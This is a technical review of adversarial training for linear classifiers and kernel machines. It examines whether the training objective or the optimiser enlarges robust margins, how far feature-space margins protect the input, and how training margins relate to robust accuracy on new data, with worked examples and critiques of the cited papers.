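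Sun and colleagues then compared leading training methods on CIFAR10 with plain training on noisy images. The leading methods had higher average certified radii but did worse on hard inputs. The researchers matched or beat those averages by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. This probably raises the average more for these neural networks than it would for linear classifiers, because the certified radius rises much more steeply for easy inputs than a linear distance does. Sun and colleagues recommend replacing the average radius with the distribution, across inputs, of the classifier's accuracy on noisy copies of each input.

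## Is it the training objective or the optimiser that enlarges the margin?

Adversarial training combines an objective, the worst-case loss, with an optimiser that lowers it. On robustly separable data, the objective guarantees only a margin of at least the attack radius c. Any further increase depends on the optimiser, and some optimisers don't even reach a margin of c.

### Many classifiers have zero worst-case loss

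The hinge loss shows this most clearly because it can be exactly zero. Under a Euclidean attack and without a regulariser, w is an exact minimiser whenever every worst-case score is at least 1:

y·wᵀx − c‖w‖₂ ≥ 1 for every training example

On the two-point data set (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), with c = 0.3, the weights (5, 0) minimise the training loss but do not maximise the margin. They give both points a score of 2.5, and the attack subtracts 1.5. Both worst-case scores are therefore exactly 1, and the loss is zero. The margin is 0.5, but the largest possible margin is 0.559.

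Dividing the condition by ‖w‖₂ shows that every minimiser has a margin of at least c + 1/‖w‖₂. Conversely, if a direction has a margin m above c, every w in that direction with length at least 1/(m − c) is a minimiser. Every direction with a margin above c therefore reaches the same minimum of the objective.

The shortest minimiser has the largest margin. On the two-point data set, this minimiser is about (3.45, 1.73), which points along (2, 1). Adding a very small penalty on ‖w‖₂² to the objective would select it.

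Gradient descent on the hinge loss doesn't select the maximum-margin direction, because it stops as soon as the loss is zero. If it starts at (6, 0), it never moves. If it starts at zero and takes very small steps, it stops about 4 degrees from the maximum-margin direction, with a margin of 0.558. The convergence results for Euclidean attacks need a loss like the logistic or exponential, whose gradient never vanishes.

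### Refitting to stored adversarial examples

Charles and colleagues study adversarial training with very few assumptions about the optimiser. In each round, the adversary perturbs every training example within Euclidean radius c. The optimiser may then return any w that correctly classifies the original examples and all the perturbed copies so far. If c is below the largest margin γ₂, such a w always exists, because the maximum-margin separator classifies every perturbed copy correctly.

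Charles and colleagues prove that the collection can take a number of rounds exponential in the dimension d to rule out small margins. Their data set has two examples, (γ₂, 0, …, 0) with label +1 and its mirror image with label −1, so only the first coordinate carries any information.

Suppose the optimiser always returns a w of length one with first coordinate ε/γ₂, for some small ε. Its margin is then ε, and the rest of w can point anywhere in the other d − 1 dimensions. The attack against w moves the positive example to (γ₂, 0, …, 0) − cw. A later classifier w′ of the same form gives this copy the score

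ε − c·wᵀw′

This is positive whenever wᵀw′ is below ε/c. An attack designed for w hardly affects w′ if w and w′ are nearly perpendicular. The margin can therefore stay at ε as long as there are new directions nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

A set of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all stay below some threshold is called a spherical code. In the plane such codes have only a few members. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the largest codes grow exponentially with d. Charles and colleagues use this to show that the margin can stay at or below ε for at least

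½ exp(k(d − 1)ε² / (γ₂ + ε)²) rounds

where k is a constant. With γ₂ = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, random directions alone give more than 10,000 rounds in 1,000 dimensions and more than 100 million in 2,000.

This is a worst case, in which the optimiser returns an unusually bad separator every time. A hard-margin support vector machine would find the best direction in the first round, without any adversarial examples. But the theorem shows that fitting every adversarial example found so far is not enough to ensure a large margin. Those examples cover only the attacks on past classifiers, whereas the worst-case loss covers every allowed perturbation of every example.

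### Gradient updates reach the attack radius

The guarantee improves greatly if the optimiser takes gradient steps. Charles and colleagues first show this for the perceptron, which adds yx to w whenever w misclassifies an example. In their adversarial version, w changes only if it misclassifies the worst-case copy of an example, and the rule adds that copy instead. If no example is longer than 1, the rule stops after at most

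((1 + c) / (γ₂ − c))² updates

The proof bounds the length of w from both sides. Each update moves w by at least γ₂ − c along the maximum-margin direction, so after T updates w has length at least T(γ₂ − c). An update happens only when the perturbed example has a score of zero or less, meaning that it is at a right angle to w or points away from it. Adding the example therefore increases the squared length of w by at most (1 + c)², so after T updates w has length at most (1 + c)√T. Both bounds can hold only if T is within the limit.

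When the rule stops, every worst-case score is positive, so the margin exceeds c, but the rule does nothing to increase it further. On the two-point data set with c = 0.3, a single update is enough. If (1/2, 1/2) comes first, w becomes (1/2, 1/2), which has a margin of 0.530, and never changes again.

For the logistic loss, Charles and colleagues prove that gradient descent lowers the worst-case loss at a rate of about ln²t / t. It reaches a margin of c after a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ₂ − c) and the number of examples n. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, has a similar guarantee with high probability if one averages the weights over the whole run. Both bounds on the number of steps grow roughly like n/(γ₂ − c)³. Charles and colleagues quote an exponent close to 2, but this leaves out a factor in their own formulas. The logistic loss never reaches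 zero, so training continues after the margin reaches c, but the guarantee doesn't cover those later steps.

They contrast this with clean training, which they say may need exponentially many steps to reach the same margin. Their example has a single training point, (1, 0) with label +1, and gradient descent starts at (0, b) with step size 1. Clean training never changes the second weight, so the first has to outgrow it, and it grows only like ln t. Reaching a margin of c takes about

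exp(bc / √(1 − c²)) steps

The exponent in their theorem is b/(1 − c), which is too large because the last inequality in the proof is reversed. For b = 1 and c = 0.95, the theorem requires nearly 500 million steps, but the margin reaches 0.95 after 22 steps.

Adversarial training still enlarges the margin much faster if the starting point is bad enough. With b = 5, clean training needs about four million steps to reach a margin of 0.95, while adversarial training needs fewer than ten. As long as the margin is below c, the worst-case score is negative, so the adversarial gradient stays large. The attack also shrinks the second weight directly, which clean training cannot do on this data. From w = 0, however, clean training finds the best direction in its first step, so in this example the adversary helps only by correcting a bad start.

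Charles and colleagues tested attack radii of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on two small data sets. One consists of points drawn from two circles in the plane, with γ₂ = 1. The other contains two species from Iris, a collection of flower measurements, with γ₂ ≈ 1.22. On both, the margin under adversarial training quickly reached c and then grew more slowly. Larger radii generally gave larger margins at any given iteration, and clean training took much longer to reach the same margins. Stochastic gradient descent behaved much like full gradient descent, with more noise on Iris.

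This is what we would expect if the objective raises the margin to c and the implicit bias of gradient descent then slowly raises it to the maximum. The size of the gap is less certain. The runs on the circles started at (0, 1), at right angles to the best direction. Such a start slows clean training, although Charles and colleagues report similar behaviour from other reasonable starts. They also tuned the step size for each radius but tried nothing above 0.1, which may have slowed clean training.

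### Retraining fully in every round

Adversarial training with one gradient step per round is gradient descent on the worst-case loss. If the optimiser instead fits the current adversarial examples completely before new ones are generated, training may never converge.

In the two-point data set, for example, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.4 on a classifier with two positive weights lowers both coordinates of each point by 0.4, which gives (0.1, −0.15) and (0.1, 0.1). A hard-margin support vector machine trained only on the latest adversarial examples then returns the direction (1, 0), which is also the robust maximum-margin direction.

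The second weight is now zero, so the adversary gains nothing by changing the second coordinate. If it leaves that coordinate alone, the examples become (0.1, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.5), and the support vector machine returns the direction (2, 5). Both weights are positive again, so the cycle repeats forever. Training alternates between the best classifier and one with an ℓ∞ margin of only 0.321, which is below the attack radius. Keeping the old adversarial examples, as in the game that Charles and colleagues study, would break this particular cycle.

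*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that such failures occur for a broad class of data distributions. The proof covers ℓ∞ attacks and the hinge loss with a penalty on ‖w‖₂². The features are independent given the label y, and feature j has mean yμⱼ. The paper calls a feature non-robust if |μⱼ| is at most c, because the attack can then cancel or reverse the feature's average relationship with the label.

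If a non-robust feature with positive mean has a positive weight, the attack makes its mean negative, so the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight. The adversary then pushes the feature the other way, which makes it look more useful than it is, and its weight becomes positive again. If there are enough non-robust features and the penalty is strong enough, the weights never converge.

Yet Balcan and colleagues prove that the same game has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the adversary nor the classifier can do better by changing strategy alone. They also prove that the equilibrium classifier is unique and gives no weight to non-robust features. In the equilibrium they construct, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean. The feature then has no average relationship with the label, so the classifier gains nothing by using it again. On the two-point data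 set, the adversary can achieve the same effect by continuing to lower the second coordinate after its weight has reached zero.

Minimising the closed-form worst-case loss also gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. The objective is therefore sound here, and the failure comes from the alternating procedure used to minimise it.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on simulated data with about 2,000 features. One robust feature matched the label 70% of the time, and the others were weak and non-robust but very accurate in combination. The alternating procedure reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimising the closed-form loss gave 70% on both, the most the robust feature allows.

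They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST, with an ℓ∞ radius of 64/255 and five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% for the alternating procedure and about 80% for the closed-form loss. With one gradient step per round, the gap nearly disappeared. Adding a second step lowered the alternating procedure's robust accuracy by about 10 points, and adding a third increased the total drop to almost 20 points.

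One gradient step per round follows the same gradient as the closed-form loss, which explains the single-step result that Balcan and colleagues call surprising. Extra steps are harmful because they fit the classifier to attacks computed against an earlier version of it.

### A loss that stays high under ℓ∞ attacks

Gradient descent on the worst-case loss has a related difficulty under ℓ∞ attacks. Feng and Paudice prove that for every radius c between 0 and 2 and every number of steps T above 64/c, there is a robustly separable data set on which the loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on c. No fixed step size avoids this. If training continues indefinitely on that data set, the loss also rises infinitely often.

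The data set is a single example with label +1. Its first coordinate is 2, and its other q² coordinates are each 1/q, where q = 4T². The attack cancels all the small coordinates, so the robust maximum-margin direction uses only the first coordinate.

Gradient descent therefore has to bring the small weights close to zero, and the term c‖w‖₁ makes this hard. Its slope is just as steep next to zero as far away, so a step with a constant step size tends to overshoot. The small weights jump back and forth across zero, and ‖w‖₁ adds up the sizes of all of them. The smaller example from earlier, with 10,000 coordinates of 0.01, already behaves this way at a radius of 0.5 and a step size of 1:

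| Step | First weight | Each small weight | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 23 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.485 | 2,470 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.025 | 117 |
| 4 | 5.5 | −0.465 | 2,363 |

A very small step size limits the jumps but makes the first weight grow too slowly. With step size η, the first coordinate adds at most 4ηT to the worst-case score in T steps, so the loss hardly falls if η is far below 1/T. With large step sizes, the small coordinates subtract at least ηcT²/2, which is more than the first coordinate can add.

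The loss falls much more reliably in clean training than in adversarial training. Feng and Paudice cite an earlier theorem that the clean logistic loss may oscillate at first but eventually falls steadily, and that a step size proportional to T can reduce it to about 1/T² after T steps.

This is all consistent with their proof that, under ℓ∞ attacks, the direction converges for every constant step size. On any fixed data set, the first weight keeps growing until the small weights are negligible beside it. The loss then falls to zero roughly as 1/t, times a factor that depends on the data. The negative result fixes T first and then picks a data set for which this factor is large enough to delay convergence past the first T steps. The occasional rises don't prevent convergence either, because the jumps shrink as the loss falls.

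The construction also needs about 16T⁴ features for T training steps. For c = 0.5, the theorem applies from 129 steps onwards, which already requires more than four billion features. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all data sets, but it does not predict that training will fail on ordinary data.

### Faster optimisers, with and without an adversary

If the optimiser is responsible for the margin beyond c, a better optimiser should enlarge it faster. Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Mathematical Programming* in 2025, prove this for most attack norms with the exponential loss. The table extends their Euclidean rates to ℓq attacks and gives the gap to the largest robust margin after T steps. Scaled steps are those divided by the current worst-case loss:

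| Attack norm | Scaled gradient steps | With Nesterov acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | not covered | not covered |
| 1 < q ≤ 2 | log n / T | log n / T² |
| 2 < q < ∞ | not covered | log n / T |
| q = ∞ | not covered | not covered |

The limits on the radius are the same as in the Euclidean case, except that the ℓq margin of the support vector machine's direction replaces γ₂. For scaled gradient steps, the constant in the bound also tends to infinity as q approaches 1. The error in direction shrinks more slowly, as the square root of these rates.

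Wang and colleagues obtain the rates by treating training as a game. One player chooses w, another weights the examples, and a separate player for each example chooses its perturbation. Scaled gradient descent is equivalent to particular strategies for these players. The strategies have low regret, meaning that each player does almost as well on average as with the best fixed choice in hindsight. When every player has low regret, the robust margin is nearly maximal.

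Clean training can be faster still. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast* (2023) shows that, under mild conditions, gradient descent can't converge faster than its known rate of 1/log t, and gradient descent with normalised steps can't converge faster than 1/t. Both methods get stuck in a region where the gradient barely turns w towards the maximum-margin direction. The paper instead stretches w repeatedly during training, which moves it out of that region without changing any predictions. The gap then shrinks exponentially fast. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that methods with such large steps could overshoot when used on neural networks.

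Linear classifiers can also be trained adversarially without gradient descent. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* uses the convexity of the problem to develop specialised solvers for large data sets. But if many classifiers have zero worst-case loss, the solver still determines which one training produces, unless the objective includes a regulariser.

A suitable optimiser can find the most robust direction without adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result on steepest descent, which measures the length of each step in a chosen norm and moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On clean separable data, it maximises the margin normalised by that norm of w. With the ℓ1 norm, each step changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and the method maximises the ℓ∞ margin. On the two-point data set, the first weight always has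 the larger gradient, so training from zero gives the direction (1, 0) from the first step, which is the most robust direction against ℓ∞ attacks.

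## Does a margin in a kernel's feature space protect the input?

Many support vector machines are not linear in their inputs. They map each input x to a point Φ(x) in a feature space and separate the classes there with a hyperplane. That hyperplane has a Euclidean margin, and the results about Euclidean attacks apply to it. But an attacker changes x, not Φ(x), so a large feature-space margin helps only if small changes to x cause small changes to Φ(x).

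### Kernels and the robust kernel machine

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that returns the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) without computing either of them. For a norm-regularised classifier, the best w is always a weighted sum of the mapped training points, so the score of a new input x is

Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b

with one coefficient αᵢ per training example. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖₂² / 2σ²), whose length scale σ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. The boundary is flat in feature space but usually curved in input space.

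Xu and colleagues extend their equivalence between robustness and regularisation to a kernel's feature space. The adversary now moves the mapped points Φ(x) directly, by a total distance of at most c. If no hyperplane in feature space separates the data, the worst-case hinge loss again equals the clean hinge loss plus c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w in feature space.

With a Gaussian kernel, the most popular choice, however, the condition holds only if the training set contains the same input with both labels. For any set of distinct inputs, the matrix of kernel values is invertible, so some choice of the coefficients αᵢ reproduces any labels exactly. The data are therefore separable in feature space, and Xu and colleagues point out that the penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as it is for separable data in the linear case. The adversary in that worst-case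 loss also perturbs features instead of inputs.

### From feature-space distance to input distance

The squared distance between the images of two inputs x and x′ in feature space is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). A lemma by Xu and colleagues assumes that this squared distance is at most f(‖x − x′‖₂²) for some continuous, non-decreasing function f with f(0) = 0. Changing an input by δ then moves its image by at most √f(‖δ‖₂²). If the image is further than that from the hyperplane, the change cannot flip the prediction. Such an f exists for any continuous kernel on a bounded set of inputs.

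A margin in feature space can protect the input only if the kernel is continuous. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 when x = x′ and 0 otherwise. With four training points, two from each class, the images are perpendicular to each other and the maximum-margin separator has a feature-space margin of 0.5. Yet even a tiny change to a training point produces an image perpendicular to all four, with a score of zero, so the margin gives no protection in input space.

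The Gaussian kernel behaves much better. Every image Φ(x) has length one, and two inputs at distance r have images at distance √(2 − 2exp(−r²/2σ²)). For small r this is close to r/σ. Solving for r shows that an input whose image is at distance m from the hyperplane keeps its prediction under every Euclidean perturbation shorter than

σ√(−2 ln(1 − m²/2))

The guaranteed radius is about 0.100σ for m = 0.1 and 0.517σ for m = 0.5. Any two images in feature space are less than √2 apart, so a hyperplane between two classes has a margin below √2/2 ≈ 0.707. The radius guaranteed for a whole training set is therefore always below 0.76σ.

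That is restrictive for images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 40/255 on a 784-pixel image can have a Euclidean length of about 4.4. No training margin could guarantee protection against it unless σ were above 5.8.

The actual distance to the boundary can be much larger than the guaranteed distance. The guarantee allows for an attacker who can move the image straight towards the hyperplane, but the images of real inputs form a curved surface, and the straight path usually leaves it. An appendix by Xu and colleagues wrongly states that for kernels like the Gaussian, perturbing the input has the same worst-case effect as perturbing the image within the matching radius. If w = Φ(x), the score of x is already 1, the highest that any input can reach, but a free perturbation in feature space can raise it further. The worst-case effect of perturbing the input is at most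 that of perturbing the image, which is enough for the guarantee.

A small example shows how loose the guarantee can be, and why margins for different values of σ are not comparable. Two training points with opposite labels lie two units apart. For every σ, the maximum-margin separator in feature space gives the same boundary in input space, halfway between the points, so each point is exactly 1 unit from the boundary.

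| σ | Feature-space margin | Guaranteed input radius | Actual input distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.242 | 0.98 | 1 |

As σ grows, the feature-space margin falls by two thirds and the guaranteed radius more than doubles, although the classifier does not change. Feature-space margins therefore can't be compared across kernels, and choosing the σ with the largest margin would give the weakest guarantee.

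Rougher kernels give much weaker guarantees. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖₂/σ), has a sharp peak at x = x′, so small changes to an input move its image a long way in feature space. A feature-space distance of 0.1 guarantees an input-space radius of only 0.005σ, a twentieth of the radius for the Gaussian kernel.

### Training against perturbed features

The inequality also gives a way to train. The worst case over inputs has no closed form for a kernel machine, because the score is not linear in x, but the worst case over a ball in feature space does. Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, replace an input attack of radius c with a feature-space attack of radius c′, the largest distance that the input attack can move an image. For a Gaussian kernel, c′ = √(2 − 2exp(−c²/2σ²)). Their objective is

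½‖w‖² + (C/n) · Σ max(0, 1 − y(⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + b) + c′‖w‖)

where n is the number of examples and ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ is the inner product in feature space. This is the linear per-sample worst-case hinge loss, plus the usual norm term, in a different space.

Computing all the kernel values is slow for large data sets. Wu and colleagues therefore use one randomly chosen training example and one random feature, a cosine wave with a randomly drawn frequency, in each step. Averages of such features approximate the kernel. This reduces the computation from the order of n²d, for n training examples and d input coordinates, to td after t steps, and the program can store random seeds instead of the features. They prove that the method converges to the optimum at rate 1/t, and they report robustness to several attacks with about as much training computation as the same algorithm needs without an adversary.

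Yet an ordinary kernel support vector machine can produce any boundary that their objective produces. The rescaling argument from the linear case also applies here, so apart from ties, adding the feature-space adversary has the same effect on the boundary as changing C. Adding the adversary may be a convenient way to choose C, but to test its benefit fairly, one would need to compare it with an ordinary machine whose C had been tuned for robust accuracy.

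The substitution can also greatly underestimate robustness. Once c exceeds 0.76σ, c′ exceeds 0.707, and no hyperplane can separate two classes under the feature-space attack. In the two-point example with σ = 0.5, separation becomes impossible above an input radius of 0.38, although the classifier withstands every input attack of radius below 1.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, apply the same idea to regression, where the target y is a number and there is no decision boundary. They use the squared loss and let the adversary move each Φ(x) by up to δ. The worst-case loss on an example is then

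(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

where f is the fitted function and ‖f‖ is its length in feature space. They prove that this is at least as large as the worst-case loss over any set of input perturbations that move Φ(x) by no more than δ. A low feature-space loss therefore guarantees a low input-space loss for those perturbations, which is the sense in which the problem is a relaxation of ordinary adversarial training.

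The table that converts δ into an input radius contains an error for the Gaussian kernel, because the derivation leaves out a square. For a kernel written as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), the correct radius is

√(ln(2/(2 − δ²)) / γ)

and the printed formula has δ in place of δ². At δ = 0.01 the correct radius is 0.007/√γ, a tenth of the printed one. The relaxation result itself is unaffected.

Their algorithm alternates between two simple steps. It fits a weighted kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty λ‖f‖², and then uses the result to update the weights and λ. The formulas follow from writing the square of a sum as a minimum over sums of squares. With r for the error on an example, the updates are

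weight = 1 + δ‖f‖ / |r|, λ = δ² + δ · (mean of |r|) / ‖f‖

A small constant keeps the weights finite when an error is close to zero. Each round takes about n³ operations, and a few rounds are usually enough.

The method can adapt to noisy data because noisier targets leave larger errors, which automatically increase the penalty λ. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that a radius δ proportional to 1/√n gives an error on the training inputs of order sR/√n, where s is the noise level and R is the length of the true function in feature space. Kernel ridge regression reaches the same rate if λ is tuned with knowledge of s/R, but without this knowledge their bound for it is of order (s² + R²)/√n. This benefit applies even when the inputs have not been attacked.

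For robustness, they tested several training methods on Abalone, a data set of shellfish measurements. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean:

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | **0.57** | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attack, δ proportional to 1/√n | **0.57** | 0.39 | 0.13 |
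| Feature attack, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | **0.40** | 0.18 |
| Feature attack, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | **0.30** |
| ℓ∞ input attack | **0.57** | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training on perturbed features clearly improves robustness to perturbed inputs here, and a larger δ lowers clean accuracy but improves resistance to strong attacks. Surprisingly, training on perturbed features also works better than training on perturbed inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this is because the feature-space problem is easier to optimise.

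That is probably right, but it makes the input-space baseline hard to interpret. A model that ignores its input scores about 0 under every attack, so training that minimised the worst-case loss at ℓ∞ radius 0.1 should not end at −0.11. Either the optimiser stopped far from the minimum or the training radius was smaller than 0.1. The radius is 0.1 in the results table but 0.05 in the text. The ridge baseline is also weak for this purpose, because cross-validation chose its penalty for clean accuracy. A heavier penalty might have closed much of the gap.

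### Penalising the slope at each input

The feature-space ball treats every direction alike, including directions in which no change to the input can move the image. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, call such methods over-conservative and approximate the input-space problem instead. Near a training point, a small change δ alters the score f(x) by about ∇f(x)ᵀδ, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. The largest change under an ℓ∞ attack of radius c is therefore about c‖∇f(x)‖₁. For two classes and the logistic loss ℓ, they minimise

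Σ [ℓ(y·f(x)) + c‖∇f(x)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖²

For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is w at every input, so the penalty reduces to c‖w‖₁ per example. A kernel machine's score can be steep at one point and flat at another, and the penalty measures its slope at each training point separately.

The objective contains two approximations. As with a linear classifier, the attack's first-order effect on the loss is proportional to the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label. Yadav and colleagues replace this probability with its upper limit of 1, which keeps the problem convex but penalises slopes at confidently classified points as heavily as anywhere else. They also treat the score as linear within the attack radius. The gradient can change within that radius, so a low value of the objective does not guarantee a low worst-case loss, whereas it would for a linear classifier.

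The solution uses the derivatives of the kernel as well as its values at the training points. The method assumes a twice-differentiable kernel, which allows the Gaussian kernel but rules out the Laplacian. The training algorithm stores a perturbation for each example, moves it along the current input gradient and clips it to the radius c. With more than two classes, the problem is no longer convex. Training on ten classes took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression.

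### Kernel machines under attack

The same paper contains the broadest set of experiments on kernel machines. Yadav and colleagues trained classifiers with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, using the squared loss (ridge regression), the hinge loss (support vector machines) and the logistic loss, and compared them with fully connected and convolutional neural networks. Most of the tests used three sets of small greyscale images: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They ran smaller tests on two sets of colour photographs and three tabular datasets.

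For each type of model, they selected the settings with the highest clean validation accuracy. They then attacked the resulting model with 100-step projected gradient descent and with a stronger variant that adapts its step size. Their stated rule was to report the lower of the two accuracies.

Kernel machines generally lost accuracy more slowly than neural networks trained without an adversary. The most striking result is on KMNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 40/255, where these shares of the test images survived:

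| Loss | Gaussian kernel | Laplacian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | **73.4%** | 12.5% |
| Hinge | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Squared | 12.5% | 13.5% |

At the same radius, an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0% and a fully connected one 20.1%, but both had been trained at a much smaller radius, 16/255. The figure for the Gaussian support vector machine is also uncertain, because an appendix gives 3.9% for projected gradient descent alone.

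The logistic loss with a Gaussian kernel does better than the other combinations in the table. The logistic loss has no such advantage with a Laplacian kernel, nor does the Gaussian kernel with another loss, so an explanation has to account for this particular combination. One possible explanation is a flaw in the attack.

Gradient attacks can fail because the gradients are uninformative, and the measured accuracy is then too high. This is known as gradient masking. To check for it, Yadav and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. If SPSA succeeds more often than a gradient attack, the gradients are misleading. They conclude that there was no masking, because SPSA was the weaker attack for most models.

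The exception was a classifier that approximates the Laplacian kernel with 50,000 random features. On KMNIST at radius 40/255, it kept 71.2% accuracy under projected gradient descent, almost as much as Gaussian logistic regression, but only 8.1% under SPSA.

The paper reports the SPSA check for Gaussian logistic regression on FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not on KMNIST, where it reports the check for the adversarially trained version of the same model. SPSA was again the weaker attack there, which makes masking less likely but does not rule it out. For the logistic models, SPSA estimated each gradient from 32 random directions, which is few for 784 pixels, and two attacks can both fail on the same model. Like any accuracy measured with an attack, the 73.4% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

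### What the results imply for margins

The difference between logistic regression and the support vector machine is hard to explain by feature-space margins. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that Gaussian kernel logistic regression, trained for long enough without a penalty, should approach the hard-margin support vector machine with the same kernel. If the feature-space margin determined robustness, the two should be similarly robust.

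But the models in the experiment probably did not have the same kernel, because Yadav and colleagues tuned each type separately. For ridge regression and support vector machines, they tried eight length scales from 0.05 to 6 and several penalties. For logistic regression, they tried four length scales from 0.5 to 4 and several learning rates. Models with different length scales have different feature spaces, so their margins would not be comparable. The paper does not report feature-space margins for any model.

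Logistic regression also had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models. On FashionMNIST, the Gaussian version reached 87.0%, compared with 89.6% for the Gaussian support vector machine. Such a small difference cannot explain a gap of 57 points under attack, but it suggests that the model fits the training data less closely.

Early stopping could produce both effects. As in the linear case, gradient descent from zero starts in the direction with the largest average margin and slowly turns towards the maximum-margin direction. A kernel logistic regression stopped early would therefore be smoother and less accurate than the support vector machine, and could be harder to attack. This would fit the view that the average distance matters more than the minimum. The experiments do not test whether early stopping is the cause. Testing this would require measuring both kinds of margin during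 training with σ held fixed.

The tests that vary one setting at a time are easier to interpret. A larger ridge penalty improved robustness to strong attacks on all three greyscale data sets but somewhat reduced clean accuracy, as the regularisation view would predict. It gave no consistent benefit on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

Yadav and colleagues compared kernels ranging from the Laplacian to the smoother Gaussian, keeping σ and the ridge penalty fixed. On KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN, rougher kernels had higher robust accuracy, although the lemma guarantees them a much smaller input radius for the same feature-space margin. With the Laplacian kernel, smaller length scales also tended to help against strong attacks, even though they shrink the guaranteed radius at a fixed feature-space margin. These results don't contradict the lemma, because the feature-space margins may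 have changed too and the guarantee is only a lower bound. But they show that the guarantee is a poor predictor of which kernel will be more robust.

Distances measured in input space avoid this problem. Yadav and colleagues took test images that every model classified correctly (388 from FashionMNIST, 423 from KMNIST and 479 from QMNIST) and searched for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that fooled each model. On the typical KMNIST image, Gaussian logistic regression needed a perturbation nearly twice as large as the adversarially trained networks needed. The kernel machine trained with the gradient penalty had the largest distances on all three data sets. These distances measure the quantity that a margin explanation is supposed to predict, though they are again upper bounds, since a better attack might find smaller perturbations.

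Kernel machines do not have this advantage on every data set. On five pairs of classes from CIFAR10, they beat fully connected networks by at most about four percentage points, and a convolutional network did as well or better. On Adult, a table of census data, a fully connected network was clearly more robust. Yadav and colleagues cite an earlier thesis that found that Gaussian support vector machines were not robust, and attribute their own better results to proper tuning.

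Adapting the kernel to the data can also raise accuracy but reduce robustness. Recursive feature machines repeatedly rescale the input so that directions in which the score changes quickly count for more. On SVHN, this raised the clean accuracy of a Gaussian kernel machine from 62.6% to 82.5%, but lowered its robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%.

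## Does a larger training margin make the classifier more robust on new data?

A larger training margin often does not make the classifier more robust on new data, because the margin describes only the training examples, while robust accuracy on new data depends on how far new examples lie from the boundary. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites an adversarially trained network that reached about 96% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR10 but only 47% on attacked test images. Linear classifiers can have the same problem, and for them the theory shows fairly precisely when it arises.

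### A certificate for the training examples

The ℓq margin is still an exact certificate for the training examples, since by definition no smaller perturbation in that norm changes the prediction on any of them. This holds for any data and any optimiser. It may be enough if the task is to recognise slightly altered copies of a fixed set of items.

The certificate also covers new examples that lie close to a training example with the same label. If a training example is 0.5 from the boundary, a new one at most 0.2 away from it is at least 0.3 from the boundary, on the same side. But such neighbours are rare in high dimensions. If examples have 400 features, each with unit-variance Gaussian noise, even two from the same class are typically about 28 apart.

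The distance from a new input to the boundary is easy to compute without knowing the label, but it only measures how large an attack must be to change the prediction. The prediction may be wrong even when this distance is large.

### Gaussian classes

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, calculate what happens on new data exactly, for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. If the noise has unit variance in every direction and Z is a standard normal variable, then

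accuracy = P(Z < μᵀw / ‖w‖₂)

robust accuracy = P(Z < (μᵀw − c‖w‖p) / ‖w‖₂)

The training margin appears in neither formula. Error on new data depends on the average margin there, μᵀw/‖w‖₂, and under attack also on the ratio of ‖w‖p to ‖w‖₂.

They let the number of examples n and the number of features d grow together at a fixed ratio. Accuracy then depends on a few numbers that solve a small optimisation problem. Solving it for ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and half as many examples as features gives the top row of this table:

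| Direction of w | Training margin | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, Euclidean attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin separator | **1.29** | 68% | 49% |
| Mean of yx over the training set | negative | 72% | 53% |
| True mean μ | negative | **84%** | **69%** |

The maximum-margin separator withstands an attack of size 0.5 on every training example but on only about half of new examples. The best direction for new data is μ, which misclassifies about 16% of the training examples.

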